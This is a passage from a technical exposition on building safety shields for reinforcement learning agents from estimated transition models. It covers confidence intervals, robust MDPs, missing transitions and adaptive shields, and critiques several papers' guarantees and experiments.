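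r²ⁿ − 1,

which goes to 0 as r approaches 1. The theorem covers a broad class of temporal requirements, including "never reach a bad state", and also holds in games against an opponent.

The theorem's numerical bound is rarely usable. The robot's model has 102 states, so a bound of 10 points would require every probability to be within about 0.05% of its true value. For the chance of a fall, that is an error of roughly one in a million. The theorem does establish that, if the graph is right, the calculated risk approaches the true risk as the estimates improve, even for runs of unlimited length. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' work on robust MDPs also assumes an unchanged graph when bounding how much a learned shield can reduce undiscounted reward. It replaces T with a bound on the expected number of steps until the run either fails or reaches a region where it stays safe for good.

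An overlooked transition can cause a jump where the estimated model lets a run stay forever, such as a dock where the robot waits between jobs. If each hour at the dock carries a tiny unmodelled chance of an accident, an accident will eventually happen. If the robot soon leaves a state for good, a small unmodelled risk there changes the total only slightly.

### How a transition goes missing

Estimating probabilities from counts can accidentally remove a transition from the graph. Suppose the operator tests the fast lane with 500 moves. The probability that none of them ends in a fall is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 36.8%. In that case, the maximum likelihood estimate of the fall probability is 0/500 = 0, and the pit disappears from the possible next states. Any shield built on this model, including the classical one, then allows the fast lane on every move, with a proven risk of 0 but a true risk of 18.1%.

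About 1,500 moves would reduce the chance of seeing no fall to 5%. If the chance of a fall were one in a million, it would take about three million moves. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that never observing a transition, even in a large sample, does not prove that it is impossible without a further assumption, such as a minimum probability for every real transition.

However, the graph may be known from other sources. Chatterjee argues that engineers typically know which variables a step can change and lack only the probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues also assume a known graph, and consider this much more realistic than assuming known probabilities. With a known graph, an estimator can give every possible next state a positive probability from the start. One of the estimators Brorholt and colleagues use adds w − 1 imaginary observations to each count, so w = 1 gives the maximum-likelihood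 estimate.

Their experiments use w = 10. After 500 fast moves without a fall, this gives an estimate of 9/518, or 1.7%, almost nine times the true value. A risk-budget shield with a limit of 10% would then permit six fast moves. With w = 2 the estimate is 1/502, which happens to be nearly exact. Smoothing keeps the pit in the graph, but with so few falls the estimated probability depends mainly on the engineer's choice of w.

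### Probabilities, graph and labels

A learned model can have wrong probabilities, a wrong transition graph or wrong state labels. The classical shield ignores probabilities, so errors in them don't affect its guarantee as long as the graph is right. When the graph or the labels are wrong, the guarantee holds only if the errors make the model more dangerous than the real environment.

Label errors are easy to overlook because η doesn't measure them. Suppose state 60 is in front of a fire door that the robot must not block, and nobody has marked this state as bad. Every run that reaches it violates the real requirement, even if all transition probabilities are exact. The proof of the Tη bound fails at its first step, which requires the same states to be bad in both models. More observations of the robot's movements would not correct the label.

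| Error | Example | Classical shield | Shield that uses probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability, correct graph | Chance of a fall put at 0.001 instead of 0.002 | Guarantee holds | Risk over T steps can exceed the limit by up to Tη |
| Missing transition | No fall recorded in 500 fast moves | Guarantee can fail | Same bound over T steps; over an unlimited run, risk can go from 0 to 1 |
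| Extra transition | The slow lane can lead to the pit in the model but not in reality | Guarantee holds, but the shield blocks more | Same effect as a wrong probability |
| Bad state labelled safe | The unmarked fire door | Guarantee can fail | Guarantee can fail even with η = 0 |
| Safe state labelled bad | A harmless floor marking recorded as a pit | Guarantee holds, but the shield blocks more | Guarantee holds, but the shield blocks more |

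An extra transition in the model can make a shield that uses probabilities unsafe. The probabilities of all next states must add up to 1, so if the model includes a safe outcome that can't actually occur, it may assign too little probability to a real dangerous one.

### Why the agent ends up with the underestimated risks

Overestimates and underestimates might be expected to cancel out. They don't once a shield and an agent have selected among the actions.

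Suppose a warehouse has 100 fast lanes, each with a true chance of a fall of 0.002 per move, and the operator tests each with 500 moves. The estimates are right on average, since the 50,000 moves produce about 100 falls. The shield allows only lanes with an estimated chance of at most 0.001. One fall in 500 moves gives an estimate of 0.002, so the shield allows only the lanes with no recorded falls, about 37 of them. The agent earns more in fast lanes and uses them whenever it can, so every fast move it makes is in a lane whose risk the operator has underestimated. The overestimated lanes can't compensate, because the shield blocks them. Testing the 37 allowed lanes again with 500 moves each would produce an average of 37 falls.

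The shield alone causes part of this effect, by allowing actions whose risk it underestimates. The agent adds to the effect by seeking reward. An agent with no preference for speed would make many of its moves in slow lanes, where there is no risk to underestimate. When the high-reward actions are also the dangerous ones, the agent concentrates on those the shield should have blocked.

The experimental evidence for this is indirect. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields built from maximum-likelihood estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes while earning high rewards. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would underestimation unrelated to the agent's choices.

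Brorholt and colleagues observed a related effect in a simulated aircraft that has to avoid another plane. Their shield gives each transition a range of plausible probabilities and assumes the worst value in it. The ranges narrow as the agent collects data, so high-reward states, which it visits more often, look safer than states it has rarely seen. The agent earned slightly more reward and took slightly more risk than one whose shield used the true probabilities. The final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes when the shield was recomputed every 250 training episodes, and in 7.0% when it was recomputed every 2,000. In another task, with checkpoints near a gravity well, policies were safer when the shield was updated more often. The effect in the aircraft task comes from uneven amounts of data rather than lucky estimates, but with either cause, the agent's pursuit of reward affects which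 risks look small.

The Tη bound holds even if the agent favors actions whose risk is underestimated, because η bounds the error for every state-action pair, but this selection does undermine claims about typical errors. If each of 10,000 estimated probabilities has a 95% chance of lying within its stated margin of error, about 500 will lie outside it, and the agent will tend to exploit those that make a high-reward action look safe. To protect a shielded agent, a confidence level therefore has to apply to all the transitions at once.

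## Building a shield from data with a stated confidence

A shield can have a valid guarantee even when the exact transition probabilities are unknown. The engineer replaces each point estimate with an interval, makes the intervals wide enough to contain all the true probabilities at once with a stated confidence, and builds a shield that is safe for every model the intervals allow. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court et al.) does this for the risk-budget shield in five steps.

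1. Sample the environment. Try every action in every state N times and count how often each next state follows.

2. Form an interval for each transition. From the counts, compute a lower and an upper bound that contain the true probability except with a small error probability τ.

3. Divide the allowed error over all transitions. If the model as a whole may be wrong with probability δ and has ψ transitions, set τ = δ/ψ.

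4. Compute the worst-case risk. For every state, find the lowest violation probability the agent can achieve if the true probabilities are as unfavorable as the intervals permit.

5. Construct the shield. Apply the risk-budget rule with the worst probabilities in the intervals instead of exact ones.

The first three steps produce an interval MDP, a type of robust MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) surveys robust MDPs, their solution methods and their uses.

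Only the safety abstraction needs sampling. In the Pac-Man test environment, each of 28 free cells may hold a coin, so there are up to 2²⁸ coin patterns for every arrangement of Pac-Man and the ghost. Coins don't affect safety, so the abstraction omits them and has 4,624 states. An engineer may merge states only if they have the same label, the same available actions and the same probabilities of moving to each abstract state.

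### From counts to intervals

Suppose k of the N tries of an action led to a particular next state. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives the interval

k/N ± √( ln(2/τ) / (2N) ),

cut off at 0 and 1. The half-width depends on N and τ but not on k. An outcome that never occurred therefore gets as large a margin as one that occurred half the time, although counts of rare outcomes vary much less.

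The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of the count. Its upper bound is the largest probability at which a count of k or fewer still has a chance of τ/2, and its lower bound is the smallest probability at which a count of k or more does. With Beta⁻¹ for the inverse distribution function of the beta distribution, which statistical libraries provide, the bounds are

lower = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, N − k + 1) and upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, N − k),

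except that the lower bound is 0 if k = 0 and the upper bound is 1 if k = N. For an outcome that never occurred, the upper bound is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N), or roughly ln(2/τ)/N. Four times as much data halves the Hoeffding margin but divides this bound by four.

The value of τ comes from the third step. The chance that at least one interval misses its true probability is at most the sum of the chances for the individual intervals, ψτ, even if the misses depend on each other. Statisticians call this the union bound. A model with 10,000 transitions and a total δ of 0.05 needs τ = 0.000005. With N = 20,000 the two methods give these upper bounds:

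| Times the outcome occurred | Observed frequency | Hoeffding upper bound | Clopper-Pearson upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.00064 |
| 40 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.0039 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.518 | 0.516 |

The difference is negligible for common outcomes and very large for rare ones, which matter most for a shield because accidents are usually rare. Lowering the Hoeffding bound for an unseen outcome to 0.00064 would take about 15.5 million samples of the action instead of 20,000.

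*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares these and other intervals for use in model checking. It requires each interval to contain the true probability with a chance of at least 1 − τ, whatever the true probability is. Several popular intervals meet this requirement only on average or fail it for small samples. For example, the textbook Wald interval is the observed frequency plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. After 500 fast moves without a fall, its width is zero and it excludes any chance of falling into the pit. The paper finds that Clopper-Pearson is narrower for probabilities near 0 or 1, and a corrected version of the Wilson score interval is narrower near one half.

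Dividing δ among more transitions widens the confidence intervals slowly, because their width depends on τ only through a logarithm. With 100 million transitions instead of 10,000, the Clopper-Pearson bound for an unseen outcome rises from 0.00064 to 0.0011. The total amount of data is a bigger problem. If every action has two possible outcomes, 10,000 transitions belong to 5,000 state-action pairs, and taking 20,000 samples of each pair requires 100 million samples.

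Meggendorfer and colleagues also describe ways to use less of δ. If the engineer knows that an action has only one possible outcome, its probability is 1 and needs no estimate. If the action has two possible outcomes, one interval is enough, because the other follows from it and is wrong only when the first is. Under the paper's sampling assumptions, the errors for different state-action pairs are independent, so each of n pairs can have an error probability of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n) instead of δ/n. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is less than 3% larger.

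Some of their other shortcuts do not work for shields. An analyst computing the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal can ignore the other actions in any state where one action is certain to reach it. A shield must evaluate those actions too, because the agent may propose any of them.

### Computing the worst-case risk

Robust value iteration starts with a risk of 1 for bad states and 0 for all others. It then repeatedly updates every other state by

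Vₙ₊₁(s) = min over a of [ max over μ of Σ μ(s′) · Vₙ(s′) ],

where μ ranges over all probability distributions that respect the intervals for state s and action a. The agent picks the action with the lowest risk, and an imaginary opponent picks the most harmful probabilities.

The opponent's choice is easy to compute. It gives every next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous state up to its upper bound, then to the second most dangerous, and so on. Suppose three next states have risks of 0.9, 0.2 and 0, with probability intervals of 0.01 to 0.05, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.9. The lower bounds add up to 0.81, which leaves 0.19. The most dangerous state takes 0.04 and the next takes the other 0.15. The worst distribution is 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, with a risk of 0.095. Using all three upper bounds would give 0.105, but they add up to 1.25, so they are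 not a valid distribution. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) notes that the model checkers PRISM and Storm already solve interval MDPs.

The opponent chooses probabilities separately for every state and action, and may choose differently each time the agent returns. This keeps the computation tractable. If the intervals were linked, for instance if a slippery floor in one aisle implied a slippery floor in the next, finding the best policy would be NP-hard in general. Ignoring such links is safe but can overstate the risk, because the opponent may combine probabilities that never occur together.

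### The robust risk-budget shield

The shield needs a function β that is at least the worst-case risk of every state. An engineer has to check that β is 1 in bad states and that one more update does not increase it anywhere. If β at the initial state exceeds the limit p, the construction fails and there is no shield. Otherwise the shield works as it does with exact probabilities, except that it tests the agent's budgets α(s′) against the worst distribution the intervals allow:

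max over μ of Σ μ(s′) · α(s′) ≤ q, and α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′,

where q is the current budget.

For the two-lane robot, suppose the fast lane is equally risky everywhere and the slow lane is known to be harmless. Only one probability is then unknown. The operator tests the fast lane 11,500 times and sees 23 falls, which is the true rate of 0.002. At 95% confidence, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is about 0.003. Each fast move now reduces the budget of a surviving robot to

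q′ = (q − 0.003) / 0.997,

and a budget of 0.1 lasts for 35 fast moves, where the true model allows 52. The true risk of those 35 moves is 6.8%.

Other methods allow far fewer fast moves with the same data. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.0147, which allows seven. Subtracting the Tη bound from the limit allows none, as in the earlier calculation.

Assuming that the fast lane is equally risky everywhere greatly reduces the data needed. Without this assumption, the operator has to estimate 100 probabilities, one for each position, and divide δ among them. An upper bound of 0.003 would then require roughly 33,000 test moves at each position, or more than three million in total.

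### What the theorems establish

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield violates the requirement with probability at most p in the unknown MDP. This holds because the shield keeps the risk at or below p for every model that the opponent can produce, and the true MDP is one of these models. The intervals contain the true probabilities with confidence 1 − δ, so the safety bound holds with the same confidence. Most of the technical work concerns the abstraction, since the shield uses the small model while the agent acts in the full one. The proof constructs a full-sized robust MDP that reduces to the learned model and includes the true environment.

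The guarantee holds throughout training and does not require a large N. With little data, the intervals are wide, so the shield is restrictive or does not exist, but it is no less safe.

A further theorem bounds how much reward the shield can cost. Suppose rewards lie between −Z and Z, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. The best policy under the shield then earns at most 2Zε/(1 − γ) less than any safe policy, where ε is the smallest value, over all numbers of steps T, of

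ε_β + γᵀ + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ).

Here η is the largest total variation distance between the true probabilities and any the intervals allow, and Δ is the largest difference between the lowest achievable risks in the learned and the true model. The margin κ measures how far below the limit some policy stays even in the worst case. The bound has three sources of loss:

- The term ε_β is the cost of using an upper bound β instead of the exact worst-case risk. More computation reduces it.
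- The fraction is the cost of the mismatch between the learned model and the true one. More data reduces it.
- The term γᵀ comes from the proof, which follows the best safe policy for T steps and then switches to the policy with the lowest worst-case risk. A later switch loses less reward but gives the model error more steps to accumulate.

The bound proves that the loss vanishes as the data and the computation improve, but it is too loose for planning an experiment. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.05, η = 0.001, and both ε_β and Δ equal to zero, it permits a loss of about 90% of the largest possible difference in reward. Reducing η to 0.00001 lowers this to about 9%. The version for undiscounted rewards replaces T with a bound on the expected run length. For the robot, the paper's general formula for that bound gives a number with more than 270 digits, although every run ends within 100 moves. An engineer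 who knows a limit on the run length should use it instead of the formula.

Both reward bounds also require that the history of abstract states determines the history of full states, but the safety theorem does not. In Pac-Man, this condition holds for the coins because Pac-Man's path determines which coins are left.

### Why data alone cannot exclude a transition

The upper bound on the probability of an outcome that never occurred shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero, and the opponent may set the outcome's probability as high as that bound.

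Suppose the operator doesn't know whether the slow lane can also lead to the pit. After 11,500 slow moves without a fall, and with δ divided between the two lanes, the upper bound on the probability of a fall per slow move is 0.00038. A run of 100 slow moves now has a worst-case risk of 3.7%. The shield must reserve this risk before it permits any fast moves, so it permits about 24 instead of 35. The guarantee is still valid, but the worst-case risk would be 98% for a run of 10,000 slow moves, and it is 1 for a run without a time limit, so no shield exists for unlimited runs. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that useful guarantees for unlimited runs are impossible in general unless the engineer adds an assumption.

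One remedy is to get the transition graph from a source other than the data. The engineer then sets the probability of every impossible transition to zero and needs intervals only for the rest. Brorholt and colleagues, who learn their shield from the agent's own training data, build this into their definition of an interval MDP. In their definition, each transition either has an interval with a lower bound above zero or has probability zero.

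The other remedy is to assume a minimum probability, p_min, for every transition that exists. The engineer adds up the lower bounds on the probabilities of all the next states observed after an action. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, any unobserved transition would have a probability below p_min, which the assumption rules out. If an action always had the same outcome, this would take about ln(2/τ)/p_min trials. With τ = 0.000005, that means 12,900 trials for a p_min of 0.001 and 12.9 million for a p_min of one in a million. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe the same test but print the threshold as p_min instead of 1 − p_min. Using the printed threshold would be a mistake, because a handful of samples would be enough to pass the test.

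The data cannot confirm p_min. An engineer who sets it to 0.001 assumes that no possible accident has a chance below 0.001 per move. If each move in the slow lane actually has a 0.0005 chance of a fall, and the test removes the pit from the graph, 4.9% of runs with 100 slow moves end in a fall, as do 99.3% of runs with 10,000. It is therefore better to build the shield from a known graph where the system's physics supports one.

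### How the robust shields performed

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested four versions of the risk-budget shield on two variants each of three environments: a media-streaming buffer, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man. One version used the exact probabilities. The other three used 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair to compute maximum-likelihood estimates, intervals with a known graph, or intervals with an assumed p_min. The two interval versions had an overall confidence of 95%.

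Both interval shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. With small samples they kept the risk far below the limit but earned little reward. With more data, their rewards approached those of the shield with exact probabilities. The maximum-likelihood shields often broke the limit. In the Pac-Man variant where moves sometimes slip, no interval shield could be built from the smallest samples, because even the safest policy's worst-case risk exceeded the limit. The interval shield for an unknown graph also needed a minimum amount of data to determine which transitions exist.

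These results support the claim that point estimates are dangerous, but they are weak evidence that the interval shields meet their limits. The measured safety level comes from 15 evaluation episodes for each configuration, averaged over three random seeds. Even with no violations in 45 episodes, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 6.4%. That is too few episodes to confirm the limits of 5% in ordinary Pac-Man and 1% in one of the grid worlds. The limit in the other four environments was 50%, which is easier to test but far higher than a safety engineer would accept. Three seeds are also too few to test the 95% confidence level, since a method that failed for a quarter of all datasets would still succeed three times in a row with a probability of 42%.

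Two features of the setup limit what the experiments can show about learned models. In the first media-streaming task, the requirement limits how often the agent uses the fast setting. The agent chooses when to use it, so errors in the estimated probabilities hardly matter. In the second, the abstraction leaves out the buffer level, which changes randomly and can't be determined from the history of abstract states, so the reward bound does not apply to this task, although the safety theorem does.

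The implementation also gives the agent less freedom than the theory allows. The agent chooses how to randomize between two actions, but a fixed rule sets each next state's budget by adding the same margin to β, capped at 1. In the earlier example with two rooms and a limit of 50%, this gives each room a budget of 0.5. An agent may take the risky action half the time in either room, but it cannot always take it on the left and never on the right. The safety proof still holds, but the shield excludes some safe policies that might earn more reward.

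### Shielding a policy learned from a fixed dataset

Many operators cannot try every action 20,000 times and have only a log of past operation. Galesloot and colleagues build a shield for this setting, called offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a new policy from data collected by an existing baseline policy, without interacting further with the environment. One of the algorithms they shield, SPIBB, copies the baseline wherever the log contains few examples of an action, on the assumption that the baseline is safe. The shield removes that assumption by blocking unsafe actions in both the baseline and the new policy.

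Galesloot and colleagues begin with four steps similar to those of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. They assume a known graph, divide δ over all its transitions and use Hoeffding margins for simplicity, though they note that tighter intervals exist. The requirement is to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. The shield allows an action if the agent could still meet this requirement with a worst-case probability above 1 − θ by behaving as safely as possible afterwards.

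This threshold applies to each action separately and ignores risk already taken. The theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that every action the shield allows passes the same test in the true MDP, but it does not bound the total risk of a run. With θ = 0.1 and a worst-case fall rate of 0.003, the two-lane robot could take the fast lane on every move and fall in 18.1% of runs, as it could under the earlier per-action shield. The paper calls a policy "θ-safe" if it uses only actions that pass the test, and a reader could easily mistake this for a risk of at most θ.

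Two details of the implementation weaken even the per-action guarantee. The theorem assumes that every state has an action that passes. Where none does, the program allows the action closest to the threshold and others of similar risk, so the theorem does not apply there. The program also centers each interval on a Bayesian estimate that adds imaginary observations to the counts, but Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between the true probability and the observed frequency. With 100 samples, two possible outcomes and one of the paper's settings, an outcome that never occurred gets an estimate of 4/108, or 3.7%, instead of 0. This shift shrinks as data accumulate, but the stated confidence does not follow from the inequality unless the program widens the interval by the distance between the estimate and the observed frequency.

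Galesloot and colleagues ran larger experiments than Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, using four benchmarks: randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, a boat near a waterfall, an icy grid with holes, and a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with δ = 0.1, and reported the average reward and the average of the worst 1% of repetitions. Shielding helped most when data was scarce. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of the shielded policies earned more than the average unshielded policy at every dataset size. On the icy grid with small datasets, the shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

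In some benchmarks the shielded baseline got worse as the dataset grew. With a fixed θ, narrower intervals let more actions pass the test, including risky ones that the shield had previously blocked only because it lacked data. A risk-budget shield also permits more actions as the intervals narrow, but it still limits total risk.

Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from reward. Unsafe states carry a penalty and all other states a reward of zero or more, so a negative average proves that a policy sometimes enters unsafe states. A policy with a positive average may still enter them occasionally, because its rewards can outweigh the penalties. A thousand independent datasets would have been a good test of the confidence level. The experimenters knew the true MDPs, so they could have counted how many datasets produced intervals that contained all the true probabilities, but they report no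 such count.

### What 95% confidence refers to

The 95% confidence applies to the procedure that turns data into intervals. If many operators collected fresh data from the same environment and used this procedure, at least 95% of them would get intervals that contain all the true probabilities, and therefore a shield that keeps to its limit. For any one dataset, the intervals either contain the true probabilities or they don't. Hoeffding's inequality therefore does not justify Galesloot and colleagues' description of their confidence as conditional on the dataset. A probability for one particular dataset would require a Bayesian analysis with a justified prior.

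A confidence of 95% does not mean that 95% of runs are safe. The violation limit p applies to runs, and δ applies to datasets. Before any data exist, the chance that the operator ends up with a shield under which the next run fails is at most

(1 − δ)p + δ,

which is 14.5% for p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With a stricter limit of p = 0.001, the same δ gives 5.1%, nearly all of it from the chance of a bad dataset. It makes sense to choose δ well below p, and this is cheap. In the model with 10,000 transitions, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the upper bound for an unseen outcome only from 0.00064 to 0.00088. A small δ is especially important if a thousand robots use the same shield, because a bad dataset affects all of them at once.

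The actual confidence is often higher than the stated one because Clopper-Pearson intervals and the union bound are both conservative. But the calculation depends on three conditions, and changing δ can't compensate if they don't hold.

The formulas assume that each trial of an action is an independent draw from the same distribution. If the operator performs all 11,500 test moves in one dry week, the trials share the same weather and provide much less information than the formulas assume. The operator must also fix the number of samples in advance, because repeatedly collecting more data until a shield exists gives the intervals several chances to be wrong. Kueffner and colleagues prove that for common intervals, including both kinds described here, some transition probabilities are certain to fall outside an interval eventually if the operator recomputes it after every sample forever. The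 operator can avoid this problem by dividing δ over a planned schedule of checks or by using confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid at every sample size simultaneously.

*Access to a simulator.* Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample from a simulator, which can place the agent in any state and try any action as often as needed without harm. This provides enough data for every state-action pair, including dangerous ones that a sensible policy would never try. However, the confidence statement applies only to the simulator. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, more simulated moves will not reveal the difference, and δ does not include that error.

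The guarantee assumes that the probabilities are the same during sampling and operation. The robust shield's proof still holds if they drift within their intervals during operation, because the opponent may choose new probabilities at every step. If the fast lane's chance of a fall rises above the upper bound of 0.003, the guarantee no longer applies.

Without a simulator, the 11,500 test moves for the robot's fast lane would cause about 23 real falls. If the operator had to test all 100 positions separately, the robot would fall about 6,700 times. All of these falls would happen before the shield exists.

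## Collecting the data safely while the agent learns

The robot falls so often during testing because the operator tries the fast lane with no shield in place. If the agent instead gathers the data under a cautious shield, it never learns how risky the fast lane is. The shield blocks the lane until data show that the risk is small, but those data can come only from fast moves. With no fast moves on record, the upper bound on the chance of a fall is 1, and it is still 1 after a million runs in the slow lane.

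### Why the first step needs prior knowledge

The operator knows that the robot's slow lane is harmless. Suppose instead that nobody knows anything about either lane. In one possible environment, the left lane always drops the robot into a pit and the right lane is safe. In another, the lanes are reversed. The robot has no data before its first move, so any method picks the left lane with the same probability x in both environments. The robot falls with probability x in the first and 1 − x in the second, so its risk of falling is at least 50% in one of them.

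Without a starting set of safe actions, or some knowledge of the dynamics, no method can guarantee that the agent's first step or any later step is safe. A better algorithm would not change this, and neither would a confidence level, which only describes data already collected. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) reach the same conclusion in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*.

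A known transition graph is one form of prior knowledge, but it isn't always enough. If both lanes can lead to the pit, the graph gives no reason to prefer either.

### Re-estimating the model during training

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the graph but none of the probabilities. Every episode starts from the same initial state, as it would for a physical robot, so the agent can't sample an arbitrary state at will. Their algorithm alternates between learning the model and learning the policy:

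1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all the transitions recorded so far.

2. For each state and action, compute the probability of staying safe over the next 100 steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible after that action.

3. Allow the actions for which this probability is at least 95%. If no action passes, allow the safest one and any other within one percentage point of it.

4. Train the agent for 1,000 episodes, record every transition, and return to the first step.

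The 5% limit applies to each action, so it doesn't bound the total risk of an episode. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each state.

If the estimated model consists of intervals, the shield can be robust or optimistic. Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes the worst case, 30%, and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes the best case, 10%, and allows it, which reduces protection but lets the agent collect data on the action.

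The fallback in the third step keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it offers little protection at the start of training. Before the first update, the robust shields relied mainly on the fallback because almost every action looked unsafe. The fallback allows any action whose worst-case probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the best, so when that probability is close to zero for every action, it allows them all.

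At each step, the algorithm also gives the agent a 5% chance of bypassing the shield to explore, choosing at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks. This breaks the circle but violates the condition that every action passes through the shield. The resulting risk of a fall depends on the environment. The two-lane robot would make about 2.5 exploratory fast moves in a run of 100 steps and fall in 0.5% of such runs. A robot driving along a ledge, where one of its four actions always leads over the edge, would fall in 72% of them.

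Brorholt and colleagues also tested letting the agent explore only with actions the shield allows. Once the shield had found one acceptable route, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions. In two of the five environments, this kept it from finding better routes.

### Three ways to estimate the probabilities

The first estimator smooths the point estimate with imaginary observations. The second uses Hoeffding intervals and is the only one of the three for which the paper claims a statistical guarantee from finite data.

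The third, which the experiments use by default, comes from Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. Their linearly updating intervals start from a prior interval [L, U] for each transition and a prior strength n, which is the number of observations the prior is worth. If the transition occurred k times in N tries, the new bounds are

lower = (nL + k) / (n + N) and upper = (nU + k) / (n + N).

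The strength is higher when the observed frequencies agree with the current intervals (10 in the experiments) than when they conflict (5), so conflicting data move the bounds further. An interval can also widen again, which lets the method recover from an early mistake.

With enough data, the bounds converge to the true probability, but they never come with a confidence level. For the robot, with a prior interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999, the upper bound on the chance of a fall is close to (k + 10) / (N + 10), which is at most 10/N above the observed frequency. Random variation in that frequency shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N, so the upper bound is below the true value of 0.002 in about 2% of datasets with 11,500 fast moves, 25% with 100,000, and 42% with a million. These errors become tiny as the data grow, so the shield may still work well, but an engineer can't say how likely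 the interval is to contain the true probability.

Suilen and colleagues repeated their experiments 100 times on each of several benchmarks, and their method was the first to find an optimal policy on all of them. Policies based on point estimates were especially likely to perform worse than the learned model predicted, while policies based on intervals usually did at least as well as predicted. The agent explored by following the most optimistic model in the intervals, which is an efficient way to learn but does nothing to avoid accidents.

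### What the adaptive shields achieved

Brorholt and colleagues tested their algorithm in five simulated environments with 202 to 2,000 states, and repeated each configuration 100 times. They computed the risk of the final policies exactly with a model checker. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield that used the true probabilities.

In the aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe, although the threshold was 5%. The threshold applies to each action, so the rate over whole episodes can exceed it. The shield also relied mostly on its fallback, which does not enforce the threshold, because the other plane changes altitude at random and its behavior takes a lot of data to learn.

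An agent can still choose a dangerous path if the lookahead horizon is too short. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. With lookahead horizons from 6 to 75 steps, the final policy took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe.

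Most of the danger presumably lies near the end of the road. If it were spread evenly, each step would carry a risk of about 0.5%, and a lookahead of 75 steps would already detect a risk of 32%. More data would not fix this, because by the time the danger comes within the shield's lookahead, the agent can no longer turn back and the fallback has to allow it to continue.

A longer horizon lowers the reward. In the gravity task, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the reward from 24.6 to 1.2. Uncertainty about the probabilities lowers the reward too. With a horizon of 100 steps, the adaptive shield was about as safe as the shield with the true probabilities, but the agent's reward was 8.3 instead of 19.9.

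Robust estimates did not always produce safer policies. In the aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and the intervals narrowed mainly along that route, so the shield kept the agent on it even where an unexplored alternative might have been safer. An optimistic shield let the agent try the alternatives. Assuming the worst case in each interval is safe when judging a single action, but it can affect which data the agent collects and make the final policy more dangerous.

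The best interval between updates also varied. The table gives the average reward, then the share of unsafe episodes. In the antlion task, an ant must get around a predator and sometimes slips toward it. In the sinkholes task, the agent chooses among several goals and must avoid holes.

| Update every | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 episodes | 14.9; 12.9% | −10.7; 9.7% | 78.7; 5.4% | −2.3; 0.0% |
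| 1,000 episodes | 14.9; 8.3% | 5.3; 4.5% | 57.1; 3.6% | 8.3; 3.9% |
| 2,000 episodes | 14.7; 7.0% | 6.1; 4.0% | 57.9; 3.6% | 12.9; 8.2% |

Every update changes which actions are available, so to the agent it is like moving to a different environment. In three of the tasks, rewards dropped after an update and recovered once the policy adapted. Frequent updates made the antlion policy worse in both safety and reward. In the gravity task, they produced a perfectly safe policy with a negative reward. An engineer would have to tune the update interval for each system, and tuning it on the real system causes further accidents.

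### Whether the confidence level survives repeated updates

The confidence intervals for a fixed dataset assume that the operator chooses the number of samples in advance. Here, that number depends on the agent, the shield and the outcomes so far.

The shield affects how many outcomes the agent observes for each state-action pair, but not the distribution they are drawn from, so part of the worry is unfounded. Suilen and colleagues point out that in an MDP the next state depends only on the current state and action. Every time the agent takes the fast lane, the outcome is a fresh draw from the same distribution, however the agent came to be there.

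The stated confidence may no longer hold, because the outcomes in each lane help determine how many samples the agent collects there. The shield blocks a lane that causes several early falls, so its record stays short, but the agent keeps using a lane that has a lucky start.

After a lucky streak, the upper bound may drop below the true risk, and the shield opens a lane it should have kept closed. Later moves will reveal the mistake, but only through real falls. If an unlucky streak makes the shield close a harmless lane, an agent that explores only within the shield never collects the data that would reopen it.

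The correction is to use intervals that hold for every possible number of samples at once. Roderick and colleagues stop updating the estimate for a state-action pair after m samples, and give each interval an error probability of

δ / (2 · |S| · |A| · m),

where |S| · |A| is the number of state-action pairs. Dividing δ by the number of scheduled updates would not be enough, because at any update the count for a pair can have many different values, depending on the earlier outcomes. Confidence sequences achieve the same end without a fixed maximum.

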